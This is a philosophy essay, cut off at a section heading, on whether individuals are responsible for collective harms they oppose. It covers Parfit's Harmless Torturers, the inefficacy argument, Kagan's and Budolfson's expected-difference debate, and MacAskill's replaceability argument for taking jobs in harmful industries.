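# Individual responsibility for collective harms one opposes

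## Collective harm and the individual who opposes it

Collective harm is harm that many acts produce together, although no single act seems to make it worse. Climate change is the usual example, and philosophers say similar things about overfishing, sweatshop clothing and factory-farmed meat. Some people whose acts add up to such a harm are indifferent to it, but others would end it if they could and still drive to work, buy the shirt or take the job. Philosophers disagree about what these opponents may do and what they are responsible for, and much of the disagreement goes back to one imaginary case.

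In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot notice any single turn, but by the end the pain is severe. In a second version, each torturer instead presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called the torturers in this version the Harmless Torturers, and he thought each of them acts as wrongly as before, if only because of what they do together.

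In another variation, only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as they would be after five hundred turns. He presses his button, knowing that nobody will feel the difference. Parfit was inclined to think this man also acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, the effect of each press on the victims cannot be what makes the original thousand torturers' actions wrong, since the single torturer's press has the same effect.

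Suppose one of the thousand hates the regime. She would vote to abolish her own job, but she knows her 999 colleagues will press their buttons whatever she does.

### The inefficacy argument

This reluctant torturer has an argument for pressing her button, and so does nearly everyone who has a hand in a collective harm. Nefsky (2015), in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, gives it in a single line: my act won't make a difference, so I have no reason to act otherwise. Spelled out, it runs:

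1. The harm will be just as bad whether or not I do this.
2. If the harm will be just as bad either way, then my doing this does nothing to bring it about, and my refraining would do nothing to prevent it.
3. If my doing this does nothing to bring the harm about, and my refraining would do nothing to prevent it, then the harm gives me no reason to refrain.
4. So the harm gives me no reason to refrain.

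This is the inefficacy argument. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. People who deny premise 1 think the act makes a difference, or at least might. People who deny premise 2 think someone can help to cause or prevent an outcome even if their own act doesn't determine whether it happens. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, attributes this reply to Nefsky's more recent work. People who deny premise 3 think that taking part in a collective harm counts against an act, whatever the act achieves. Many of them speak of complicity, meaning responsibility for a wrong that others mainly commit.

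The conclusion concerns only the reason that the harm provides, and an act can be wrong on other grounds. Budolfson (2019), in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response*, describes the troublesome cases as ones where the single act seems to change nothing and to violate nobody's rights. Buying a shirt fits that description better than pressing a torturer's button does.

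In another way the conclusion is very strong. Nefsky points out in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that it rules out any moral reason to refrain, not just an obligation. So a torturer who says "I have some reason to stay at home, but I need the salary" has already rejected the argument.

### Increments, thresholds and replacements

Premise 1 can be true for quite different reasons, and people often slide from one to another.

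In some cases, the individual's act is tiny. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, imagines strolling across a fine lawn at night, past a keep-off sign. If everyone did this, the lawn would be destroyed, but one crossing leaves no visible mark. The Harmless Torturers is another such case. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses Shelly Kagan's distinction between the outcome people care about and the "underlying dimension" that drives it. The stroller changes the underlying dimension by bending the grass, but it is disputed whether he makes the lawn look any worse.

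Sometimes an individual's act makes no difference because other people's acts are enough to cause the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common pasture that becomes useless once more than a certain number of farmers graze their cows on it. Suppose it can carry twenty cows and thirty are already there, so adding a thirty-first makes no difference. A single cow can matter, since the pasture would have survived at that point without the twenty-first. But once there are thirty-one, no single owner can save the pasture by taking one home. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that more acts of a kind occur than the outcome needs. In Parfit's smallest example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excuses one, it excuses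 both, and then nobody has done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd.

Sometimes, if one person refuses to contribute to a harm, someone else will do it instead. A clerk at a letting agency refuses to post an eviction notice that she thinks is cruel, and a colleague posts it after lunch. If the clerk had posted it, this would have been a case of pre-emption, in which one person's act brings about what someone else's would otherwise have brought about. Her act would have been neither tiny nor surplus, since the eviction needed one notice. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that such cases need separate treatment, and takes an example from Bernard Williams. George, a scientist, believes that nobody should develop chemical weapons. He can have a job researching them, and if he turns it down, another scientist will take it and do equivalent work.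 A tiny act, or one of more acts than a harm requires, may still make an expected difference, which is the sum of each possible difference multiplied by its probability. But if George's replacement is certain and would be just as good at the job, the expected difference is zero.

Overdetermination and pre-emption are easy to confuse, because in both, removing any one act would not prevent the outcome. They differ in whether the other person's act also takes effect. Both bullets reach the man who is shot, so his death is overdetermined, whereas the clerk's letter pre-empts her colleague's, which never goes out if she sends hers. An act can also be pre-empted after it takes place, as in another of Parfit's cases. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it works. Parfit concludes that X and Y both act wrongly, since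 together they harm the man. He then changes the case so that Y kills the man only as the unavoidable side-effect of saving a third person's life, and knows that the man is about to die of the poison anyway. In this version, Parfit thinks, Y does what he ought to do, and X alone is the murderer.

Real harms tend to mix the structures. One car journey adds very little carbon dioxide to the air and may or may not fall near a threshold at which a particular harm sets in. If the journey isn't made, other emissions may also partly replace those it would have caused. As Venkatesh notes, where firms need permits to emit, one household's restraint frees permits for other firms to buy. An argument that answers "my emissions are too small to matter" may therefore not answer "someone else will burn it".

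### Two ways of being the best choice

Parfit's commuters can drive to work or take a bus that sits in the same traffic. Each saves some time by driving, but each extra car also delays everyone else, perhaps a hundred people by twenty seconds each, or about thirty-three minutes in total. If a driver saves ten minutes, then driving is best for the driver given what the others do, but it is not best for everyone, counting the driver's minutes the same as anybody else's. People use the phrase "the best choice given what the others do" for both senses, which causes a good deal of confusion.

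Two games help distinguish them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The name comes from a story in which the police question two prisoners separately and each gains by confessing. The payoffs below are from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001). Higher numbers are better, and Ann's payoff comes first.

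| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann gains a point by defecting, and the same is true for Ben, so they end up with 2 each instead of the 3 they could have had. They have reached a local optimum, a state that no one can improve by changing only their own choice but that they could improve by changing together. Game theorists would call it a Nash equilibrium.

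If both players are defecting and Ann alone switches to cooperating, she loses one point and Ben gains two, so the total rises from 4 to 5. (This assumes that points can be added across people, which the definition of the game does not require.) Mutual defection is therefore a local optimum only when each player considers just their own payoff. If Ann wanted the highest total, she would cooperate whatever Ben did.

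In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if and only if enough others will. Skyrms takes his version from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both are hunting hare. If Ann switches alone, her payoff drops from 3 to 0 and the total drops from 6 to 3. So this is a local optimum for both individual payoffs and the total, and even two hunters who cared only about the total could be stuck in it.

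The economist Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, named the many-person versions of these games the isolation paradox and the assurance problem. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that universal defection is the only equilibrium in Sen's first game, while universal cooperation is also an equilibrium in the second. The remedies therefore differ. The hare hunters lack confidence in each other. On these payoffs Ann should go for the stag once she thinks Ben is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same, and a phone call might be enough to persuade her. A phone call would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because even if Ann is certain that Ben will cooperate, she still gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Either the payoffs have to change (a fine of two points on defectors would work) or Ann has to come to care about Ben or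 about keeping her word. Parfit calls these the political and the moral solutions.

A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when it is repeated. In Skyrms's example, there is a 60 per cent chance of another round each time. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects, the same strategy earns 7.5 on average and constant defection earns 7. Against a constant defector, they earn 4 and 5 respectively, so each player does best by matching the other's strategy. According to Parfit, a dislike of free-riding has a similar effect, because people who have it will do their share once they know that many others will, though the dislike alone cannot give them that knowledge.

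In a large group, it is harder to know that everyone else will do their part. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose the job needs all thousand, and each of the other 999 has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of turning up. The chance that they all turn up is about 37 per cent, which is far too low for anyone with the stag hunter's payoffs to join in.

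In both games, only the players are affected. The torturers' victims are affected but are not players, so a choice that is best for everyone must take into account people outside the group that is choosing. If premise 1 is true, the thousand torturers are in a local optimum as measured by the victims' pain, because none of them can lessen it alone, although all of them together could end it.

### Wrongness, blame and what to do now

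We can ask whether the reluctant torturer was wrong to press the button, whether she is to blame, and what she must do now. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A wrong act may be blameless. Parfit imagines Clare, whose love for her child leads her to give the child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. He thinks she acts wrongly, judged impartially, but is blameless because it would be wrong for her to lose the motives she acts on. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, objects to this explanation. If a demon would torture everyone unless some particular person became malicious, it would be wrong for that person to lose the malice, but cruelty done out of it would still deserve criticism. Chappell instead defends Clare on the ground that she aims at something good.

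People can also bear some responsibility for a harm when they did nothing wrong. Nefsky retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz in which two friends have a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong but still seems to owe the gardener an apology. People can also have duties without being to blame. The political theorist Iris Marion Young studied the clothing trade, where a manufacturer who treated workers better would lose out to a harsher rival. Venkatesh reads Young as saying that it would be a mistake to blame people for acts that changed nothing, but that they still have obligations to change the outcome.

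The reluctant torturer's opposition bears differently on each of her three questions. It matters least to whether her act is wrong. Her button turns a thousand switches, and if pressing it is wrong because of its effects or because of what the thousand torturers do together, her opposition changes neither. Parfit's principle for such cases also requires that each person know the facts and believe that enough others will act, a condition she meets better than a colleague who has never thought about it.

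The reluctant torturer's opposition could matter to whether she acts wrongly if it changed what she would do in other circumstances. On Chappell's reading of the poisoning cases, it makes a moral difference whether the second killer would have killed anyway or did so only because the victim was already doomed. The reluctant torturer can say that she presses her button only because the others will press theirs. But the killer whom Parfit excuses saved a life by acting, and she saves nobody. All thousand torturers could also truthfully say the same of one another, and the torture would still happen.

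Blame depends more on her state of mind, since most people think worse of someone who enjoys the work than of someone who is distressed by it. Still, because she opposes the harm, she cannot use the common excuse that she didn't know about it.

Disapproving of the torture does not discharge any duty she has to stop it, and her indifferent colleagues may have the same duty. Unlike them, though, she has a motive to look for others who object. Parfit holds that someone can make the best choice available, given what others do, and still fail to do what she ought, if she could have persuaded her group to do something better. If two hundred of the thousand torturers secretly hate the job and all of them stopped, the victims would presumably feel the difference of two hundred fewer turns of every switch, but one of the two hundred would first have to ask whether others felt the same way.

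## The view that only the expected difference counts

The most direct way to resist the inefficacy argument is to deny premise 1, that the harm will be just as bad either way. Consequentialists need this reply most, because they judge an act by how much better or worse it makes the world. If the reluctant torturer's press changes nothing, they have no objection to it or to any of the other 999 presses, even though a thousand people end the day in severe pain.

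In its shortest form the reply is a piece of arithmetic. Allan Gibbard gave it in 1971, in a passage that Budolfson quotes, about people who use more gas than they should while the supply is under strain. What n of these cheats do together is the sum of n separate effects: the effect of one cheat when nobody else cheats, the effect of another when one person already does, and so on. If h(k) is the harm when k people act, then:

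h(n) − h(0) = [h(1) − h(0)] + [h(2) − h(1)] + … + [h(n) − h(n − 1)]

The left-hand side is the collective harm. If it is greater than zero, at least one bracket on the right is greater than zero, so at least one extra act makes things worse.

A person deciding whether to act rarely knows how many others will, so she doesn't know which bracket describes her act. Her expected difference is the sum of the brackets, each weighted by the probability that it describes her act. If she thinks every bracket is equally likely, this equals the total harm divided by n. On this view, she always had a reason to refrain but overlooked it because her act would most likely make no difference. Some critics deny that h(k) has a definite value for every k, and others deny that every bracket is equally likely.

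### What one rescuer adds

Dividing the total by the number of participants is valid here only because of the assumption about probabilities. Parfit used a pair of rescues to show that it gives badly wrong answers as a general way of calculating one person's contribution.

Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Five people are available, but one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she credits herself with an equal share of the hundred lives, she stays, because twenty is more than ten. Those ten people then die needlessly, since the other four would have raised the lift without her.

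Now suppose there are only four rescuers, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. A quarter of a hundred is twenty-five, so she leaves, and the hundred miners drown.

| | Her share if she stays | All lives saved if she stays | All lives saved if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five rescuers, ten people elsewhere** | 20 | 100 | 110 |
| **Four rescuers, fifty people elsewhere** | 25 | 100 | 50 |

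Parfit tried to fix the method by adding to her share any change her joining makes to the others' shares. With five rescuers, her joining cuts the shares of the other four from twenty-five to twenty, so she subtracts four times five from her own twenty and gets zero. With four, her joining raises the shares of the other three from zero to twenty-five, so she adds seventy-five to her own twenty-five and gets a hundred. But then each of the four counts as saving all hundred miners, so the total is no longer divided among them. It is simpler to compare what happens if she joins with what happens if she doesn't.

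That comparison strains the ordinary meaning of "benefit". If someone saves a man's life when another rescuer would certainly have done so, she has not benefited him in Parfit's sense. She would have done better to save the arm of a stranger whom nobody else could reach.

Taking a share of the total was one of five mistakes that Parfit listed in what he called moral mathematics:

1. crediting each person with a share of what the group produces;
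2. assuming that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter;
3. ignoring very small chances, when the stakes are very high or people run the risk very many times;
4. ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people;
5. ignoring effects on people because those people could never notice them.

Voting illustrates the point about small chances. Parfit used an estimate that a voter in a large, marginal American state had a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were about two hundred million Americans, so a voter who cared equally about all of them had enough reason to vote if electing the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting.

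To address small effects, Derek Parfit adapted a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, tormented by thirst, and a thousand altruists can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will serve all the men equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. If benefits that small don't count, none of the altruists has a reason to pour in their pint.

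### Parfit takes one back

Most of that list supports the view that only the expected difference counts. The exception is the claim that people must also look at the effects of sets of acts, which Parfit withdrew four years later in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough, unfinished and unpublished draft. "The mistake was mine," he wrote, and "we never need to appeal to these effects."

Parfit had come to think that he had conflated two senses of "wrong". An act can be wrong given all the facts but not given what the agent had reason to believe, or vice versa. Suppose ten miners are in one of two shafts, with even odds, and someone has to close one of three floodgates before finding out which shaft they are in. The first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in B. The second does the reverse. The third saves nine wherever they are. The expected numbers saved are five,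 five and nine, so the person should close the third gate, even though one of the others would certainly save all ten. Parfit argued that decisions and blame should depend on expected goodness.

Parfit then returned to the two men who shoot the same victim. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was cutting a life short, which is enough to make his act wrong in the sense relevant to blame. If the two had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong in agreeing, because he made the other more likely to fire. Neither explanation needs to mention what the two did together. But these explanations don't cover the case in which each is certain, without any collusion, that the other will shoot, as in a firing squad. Parfit had less to offer on this case, asking only what the men's motives were and saying that some motives might deserve blame.

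Parfit was more confident about the torturers, because the effects of their button presses add up. In the draft, he recast the man who presses his button alone as a torturer's innocent nephew, whose uncle offers him a turn on the machines during a holiday. The machines are already half primed, and the uncle says a flash of lightning did this. The nephew is acting alone if that is true, but with other people if the uncle is lying and his colleagues primed the machines. The victims feel the same in both cases, and he thought the objection to pressing the button was also the same.

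Blaming the group requires saying who is in it, and Parfit suggests in his notes for a missing section that this is hard to do without first asking whose acts had an effect. He still thought that talk of groups could be useful, because people find it hard to feel that a trivial effect on millions matters. But he preferred to overcome this difficulty by imagining the whole effect falling on one person. A driver in Los Angeles who hasn't repaired the purifier on his exhaust would picture one neighbour breathing all the pollution he spreads across the city.

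### The butcher's crates

Parfit's draft covers effects that each act makes slightly worse, but in many markets most acts seem to have no effect. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives the example of a customer deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. Kagan assumes that the bird's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of eating it instead of something vegetarian. But this bird is already dead, and the butcher doesn't track sales closely enough to care about one more.

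The butcher does have to reorder, though, and chickens come in crates of 25.

1. While 7, 13 or 23 chickens have gone, he does nothing.
2. When he has sold 25, he orders another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more birds.
3. A customer who has no idea how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of setting off an order.
4. Her expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

So she should treat the purchase as she would if the butcher rang the farm after every sale. A crate of T chickens gives a 1 in T chance of T deaths, so the expected number of deaths is one whatever the crate's size. The philosopher Alastair Norcross had made the same calculation for a whole industry. If producers respond only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and each had been eating 25 a year, then one person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, or an expected 25 birds a year.

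Kagan then corrected step 3. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken today. The fiftieth sale sets off the second order, but if that customer had walked past, the next one would have set it off. The butcher orders two crates whether he sells 66 chickens or 67, so none of the 67 customers makes a difference. If exactly 50 people had bought, each of them would have been pivotal, because without her the butcher would have ordered only one crate. The relevant chance is therefore that the day's total, including the customer's own purchase, is an exact multiple of 25. If she knows nothing about the total, that chance is still 1 in 25, and the expected difference is still one chicken.

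Kagan imagines that a chicken buyer gets a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who have reliable information that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Her expected effect is now zero, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist can no longer object to her purchase, unless it encourages other people to buy. He thinks such calls are rare enough not to matter.

### Pain that nobody notices

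The torturers don't seem to fit the butcher's pattern, because no single turn of the switch ever triggers a change the victim can feel. Parfit answered that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Kagan finds that hard to believe, since what is bad about pain is how it feels. If he is right about that and the case is possible, there is no chance that one turn makes a difference, so the expected difference is zero and the consequentialist can't appeal to it.

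Kagan argues that the case is impossible. With the current off, the victim says that he is not in pain. If no single turn changes how he feels, he must give the same answer after one turn, after two, and so on up to a thousand. But after a thousand turns he is in agony and says so. At least one turn must therefore have changed how he feels. The change could be slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might notice the change only when he compares each of two neighbouring settings with no current, not when he compares them with each other. So the torturers are in the butcher's position, in that some turns hurt and others don't.

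Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, quotes Nefsky's estimate that the expected effect of one turn is a fifth of a barely perceptible difference, so a thousand turns add up to two hundred such differences. The reluctant torturer's press, which turns all thousand machines, therefore adds two hundred on average, as much as one victim suffers in the whole day. Her case differs from the call from New Haven because, although she knows that 999 colleagues will press their buttons, she doesn't know which turns hurt.

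Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year, denying that there has to be a triggering act. If a village overfishes its lake, there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, and so no fish whose removal takes the population across it. She also imagined a machine that registers only whole kilovolts, while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the voltage is close to a kilovolt, the display could change at any moment, and when it does, the cause is most likely some mechanical or environmental fluctuation. She argued that it would be a mistake to say the display would not have changed without the last billionth of a volt. Similarly, the victim's answer may change at a particular turn without that turn causing the change.

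Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, answered that only the word "healthy" is vague in the lake case. Each fish will have a definite number of offspring, and each removal makes the population's prospects a little worse, or occasionally a lot worse. People disagree only about when to stop calling those prospects good. For the machine, he proposed holding the fluctuation fixed. Given the exact conditions in the room at that moment, the display would change at some minimum voltage, so some increment, perhaps an earlier one, raised the voltage to that level.

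That isn't quite enough, for the reason Kagan gave about the 67 customers. If many more increments followed the one Chappell picks out, the voltage would have passed the minimum without it. But consequentialists need only show that some increments raise the chance that the display reads one kilovolt. That chance starts near zero and ends near one, and the total rise is the sum of the changes from each increment, so some increments raise it. Random fluctuations spread the effect over many increments without removing it.

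Nefsky's example about fairness is harder to answer. Two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, and one gets a single drop more than the other. Most people would say that nothing unfair has happened. If they are right, what matters is rough equality, and then the thing people care about seems to be vague, as well as the word for it. When a commenter raised this with Chappell, he admitted that it was a more compelling sort of case. He suggested that each drop might make the division very slightly less fair, or that there is a sharp line which nobody can locate. Both suggestions are hard to believe about one drop in millions of gallons. But the objection has limited reach, because most of the collective harms people worry about are harms like pain, hunger and early death, which don't consist in falling on the wrong side of a vague category.

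Chappell now thinks the belief that people can collectively cause harm without any individual making a difference is incoherent, or at least unmotivated. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) he traces it to errors such as treating a tiny chance as no chance, or assuming that because the first act in a series may well do nothing, the same is true of all the later ones. He also objects to the claim that a system responds only to large changes, since enough small changes make a large one. Fanciullo, however, calls Kagan's approach untenable, for the reasons Nefsky gave.

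### Unsold T-shirts

Budolfson is willing to suppose that every collective harm has precise thresholds, so his objection doesn't depend on vagueness. He objects that a probability of 1 in 25, or more generally 1 in n, is right only for someone who has no idea how far away the nearest threshold is. He thinks most of us do have some idea, in effect as if the New Haven Friends called us every day.

Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement that say "HOORAY FOR CONSEQUENTIALISM!" They cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers at the end to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month, so crossing that threshold means 5,000 more shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt,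 there would have to be a 1 in 5,000 chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy one this month. Budolfson says the real chance is dramatically lower.

Suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of roughly one sixteen-millionth of a shirt, which is very small but not zero.

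The same calculation can also give an expected effect above the average. If sales hovered around 17,500 instead, the chance of landing exactly on the threshold would be about 1 in 2,000, and each purchase would have an expected effect of 2.4 shirts. A buyer who knows that a threshold is near has more reason not to buy than Kagan's formula implies.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like Richard's basement than like Kagan's butcher. Meat passes its date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and ends up as dog food, and slack like this at every stage can keep one person's choice from affecting the farm. Ranchers often raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, so even if one shopper somehow moved the price by a cent, herds would hardly change. He also points out that if factory farmers deliberately bred more animals and wasted more meat, so that no single purchase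 could have any effect, then by behaving worse they would have made it acceptable, on consequentialist grounds, to buy from them.

But slack alone is not enough for Budolfson's argument. Kagan's butcher has slack too, since he starts with 30 chickens and reorders when he is down to 5. As long as he keeps topping up the same reserve, he orders about one chicken for every chicken he sells. Richard, by contrast, prints the same number of shirts over a range of thousands of sales, which he can afford to do because the shirts cost him almost nothing. A farmer who raised a third more chickens than anybody bought, year after year, would presumably cut back. Budolfson's other main example, electricity, has a similar weakness. He says that when one household turns off its lights, the expected effect on the power produced is essentially zero. But a grid stores little energy, and over time the generators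 have to supply roughly what people use, plus losses. His remarks about ranchers are more damaging, because if supply responds weakly to demand, the expected difference really is smaller than the average. But smaller than the average does not mean as small as one sixteen-millionth, and the size will vary from one product to another.

Chappell's own reply is that consumption is less predictable than Budolfson needs it to be. Social movements do change what people eat, and someone who is thinking of giving up chicken for moral reasons can hardly be sure that few others are thinking the same. Even a little doubt of this kind can greatly increase the expected effect of a purchase while leaving it very small. Suppose Richard's customer allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that a craze has begun, and that in a craze any sales figure between 15,000 and 25,000 is equally likely. Her expected effect rises about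 eight-thousandfold, but only to a two-thousandth of a shirt. Chappell is right that past sales can't justify extreme confidence, but doubt about the future doesn't bring the expected effect back up to the average effect unless there is a lot of it.

### A Sunday drive

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a further problem, taken from Budolfson, about timing. Even if a car trip pushes greenhouse gases past a harmful threshold, the rest of the world is emitting all the time, so they would have passed it a tiny fraction of a second later anyway. The economist and philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even that tiny delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the delay is as likely to change things for the better as for the worse, so the two possibilities cancel out. She does allow one real chance of doing harm, because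 global emissions may some day peak. If the peak fell exactly on a threshold, every drive would have been pivotal, like every purchase on a day when the butcher sells exactly 50 chickens.

There may be a stronger case for counting the fraction of a second. People emit roughly forty billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 1,300 tonnes a second, so a drive that produces ten kilograms brings later thresholds forward by about eight millionths of a second. If crossing a threshold made life lastingly worse for eight billion people, those fractions of a second would add up to nearly eighteen hours of one person's life. Parfit would count those hours, but anyone who shares Kagan's doubts about harms that nobody can feel will find that harder.

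Nefsky thinks the view faces a problem whether the expected harm of a single drive is large or small. She describes a Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic highway on Sundays for fun. If the expected harm of one drive is too small to outweigh her enjoyment, none of her drives is wrong, which Nefsky finds implausible. If it is large enough, Lavish's drive is wrong, but so is a drive by Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. Green's trip is longer but her car is more efficient, so the trip can produce exactly the same emissions as one of Lavish's drives.

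A consequentialist could accept this and say that the two drives are equally bad but that Lavish takes many more of them. Kagan also leaves room for a softer verdict. He says that consequentialists condemn acts with negative expected value, but leaves open whether they forbid them. But Nefsky's point is that Green seems to be doing nothing wrong at all, and there is no obvious way to tell her apart from Lavish by judging drives one by one.

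### Can consequentialists defeat themselves?

Chappell thinks many of these objections don't count against the view. If everyone else is determined to cause a disaster and one person can't stop it, he thinks it isn't embarrassing for a theory to imply that this person needn't bother. He thinks it would be embarrassing if people who all followed the theory correctly together produced a result that was bad by the theory's own standard.

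He argues that Budolfson's buffers don't lead to that conclusion. Suppose that 10,000 people would have to give up chicken before producers noticed. If only 3,000 people would ever do so for moral reasons, they can achieve nothing even together, and nobody has failed by continuing to eat it. If 50,000 would, each of them has reason to doubt that the buffer will hold, so giving up chicken again makes an expected difference.

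Nefsky describes another kind of case, in which a thousand torturers share a single victim and each gets a nice back massage for taking part. The massage is clearly perceptible and the expected increase in pain is not, so the benefit of each act seems to outweigh its expected harm. But if it does, then a thousand massages outweigh all the pain, and a consequentialist who approves of each act has to approve of the total. Many people will think this total is monstrous, and they may be right, but they are then objecting to adding up small pleasures to outweigh one person's agony, whoever causes it. Chappell points out that someone who gives extra weight to the worst off can reject both the total and the individual acts.

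His answer about the buffers is less secure, because it depends on what the 50,000 expect of one another. If each is confident that hardly anyone else will give up chicken, each is right, given that belief, to go on buying it. The buffer then holds, and their belief turns out to be correct. Parfit saw this problem in his draft and illustrated it with a landscape in which higher ground is better. Sometimes people who could do better together are in a flat valley, where one person can move without loss, so anyone who sees the slightest chance that others will move should try. But if moving involves even a small loss, the valley becomes a low peak, and whoever steps off it alone makes things worse. The two hunters who are both chasing hare are on such a peak.

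Parfit thought that consequentialists who knew each other to be consequentialists would usually reach the highest ground, because it was the obvious place to meet. He admitted that they would sometimes fail, for example if a credible joker had told each of them that the others were staying put, and he blamed the joker. But strangers in a supermarket can expect the worst of each other even when no one has misled them, and Gibbard's calculation doesn't correct their expectations because it uses their own probabilities.

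Expected differences help an opponent even less when she knows that a particular person is waiting to replace her, as with the clerk who won't post the eviction notice. She knows that the expected difference from her refusal is zero.

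## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

People use this argument to justify working in industries whose harms they oppose. An engineer who worries about the climate can say that if she turns down a job at an oil company, another engineer will take it and the company will produce just as much oil. The philosopher William MacAskill went further and argued that taking such a job can be better than refusing it.

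### Sophie and the oil company

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) describes a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity as a doctor in a poor country, where she would save ten lives a week. But such posts are competitive, and if her replacement would save nine, she adds only one life a week. Or she could take a job that pays $150,000 a year, live on the $50,000 that the charity would have paid her, and give away enough to employ two charity doctors. Someone else would have filled that job too, but probably wouldn't have given away much of the salary, so hardly any of the good done by her donations would have happened without her.

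MacAskill also considers careers he calls morally controversial, such as working for an oil or arms company or speculating on wheat. These often pay more because fewer people want them. He claims that it is often ethically better to take such a job and donate than to donate from a harmless job that pays less. He ranks careers by the altruistic reasons for taking them, and doesn't say that anyone is obliged to take the top one.

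His argument about the oil company runs roughly like this:

1. If Sophie turns the job down, someone else will take it.
2. Her replacement would cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be emitted as she would, and possibly more, since Sophie cares about the climate.
3. So nobody is worse off if she takes the job.
4. The people who receive her donations are better off.
5. So if everyone whom climate change threatens knew all this, they would ask her to take it.

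The last step is a reply to the objection that Sophie is sacrificing some people for others, like a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five. The cases differ because the surgeon's victim would not ask for the operation.

The wheat trader is harder to defend. She would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people, some of whom would rather she didn't take the job. MacAskill replies that she foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. He compares a trader who does less harm in total than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway train away from five people and towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks her donations have to do far more good than her trades do harm.

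MacAskill challenges anyone who rejects this argument to explain why Oskar Schindler acted well. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. The example supports MacAskill's main point, that it matters what the replacement would have done. But it doesn't justify the choice of an engineer who does the job just as her replacement would and keeps the salary, and most people who say "someone else would do it" are in her position.

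*If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, objected that the argument could justify anything from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration-camp guard, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do the work and partly because it would give philanthropy a bad name. The blogger replied that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools and probably thought of himself as a national hero. In a comment below the post, Chappell suggested a better distinction. A hit man's work consists of violating people's rights, whereas a law-abiding banker at most contributes to harm indirectly, so only the banker can appeal to replaceability. The blogger responded with the example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill.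 Chappell's distinction may survive this example, since the ten intend a murder, but anyone who draws it has accepted that replaceability alone doesn't make a job permissible.

### The replacement's old job

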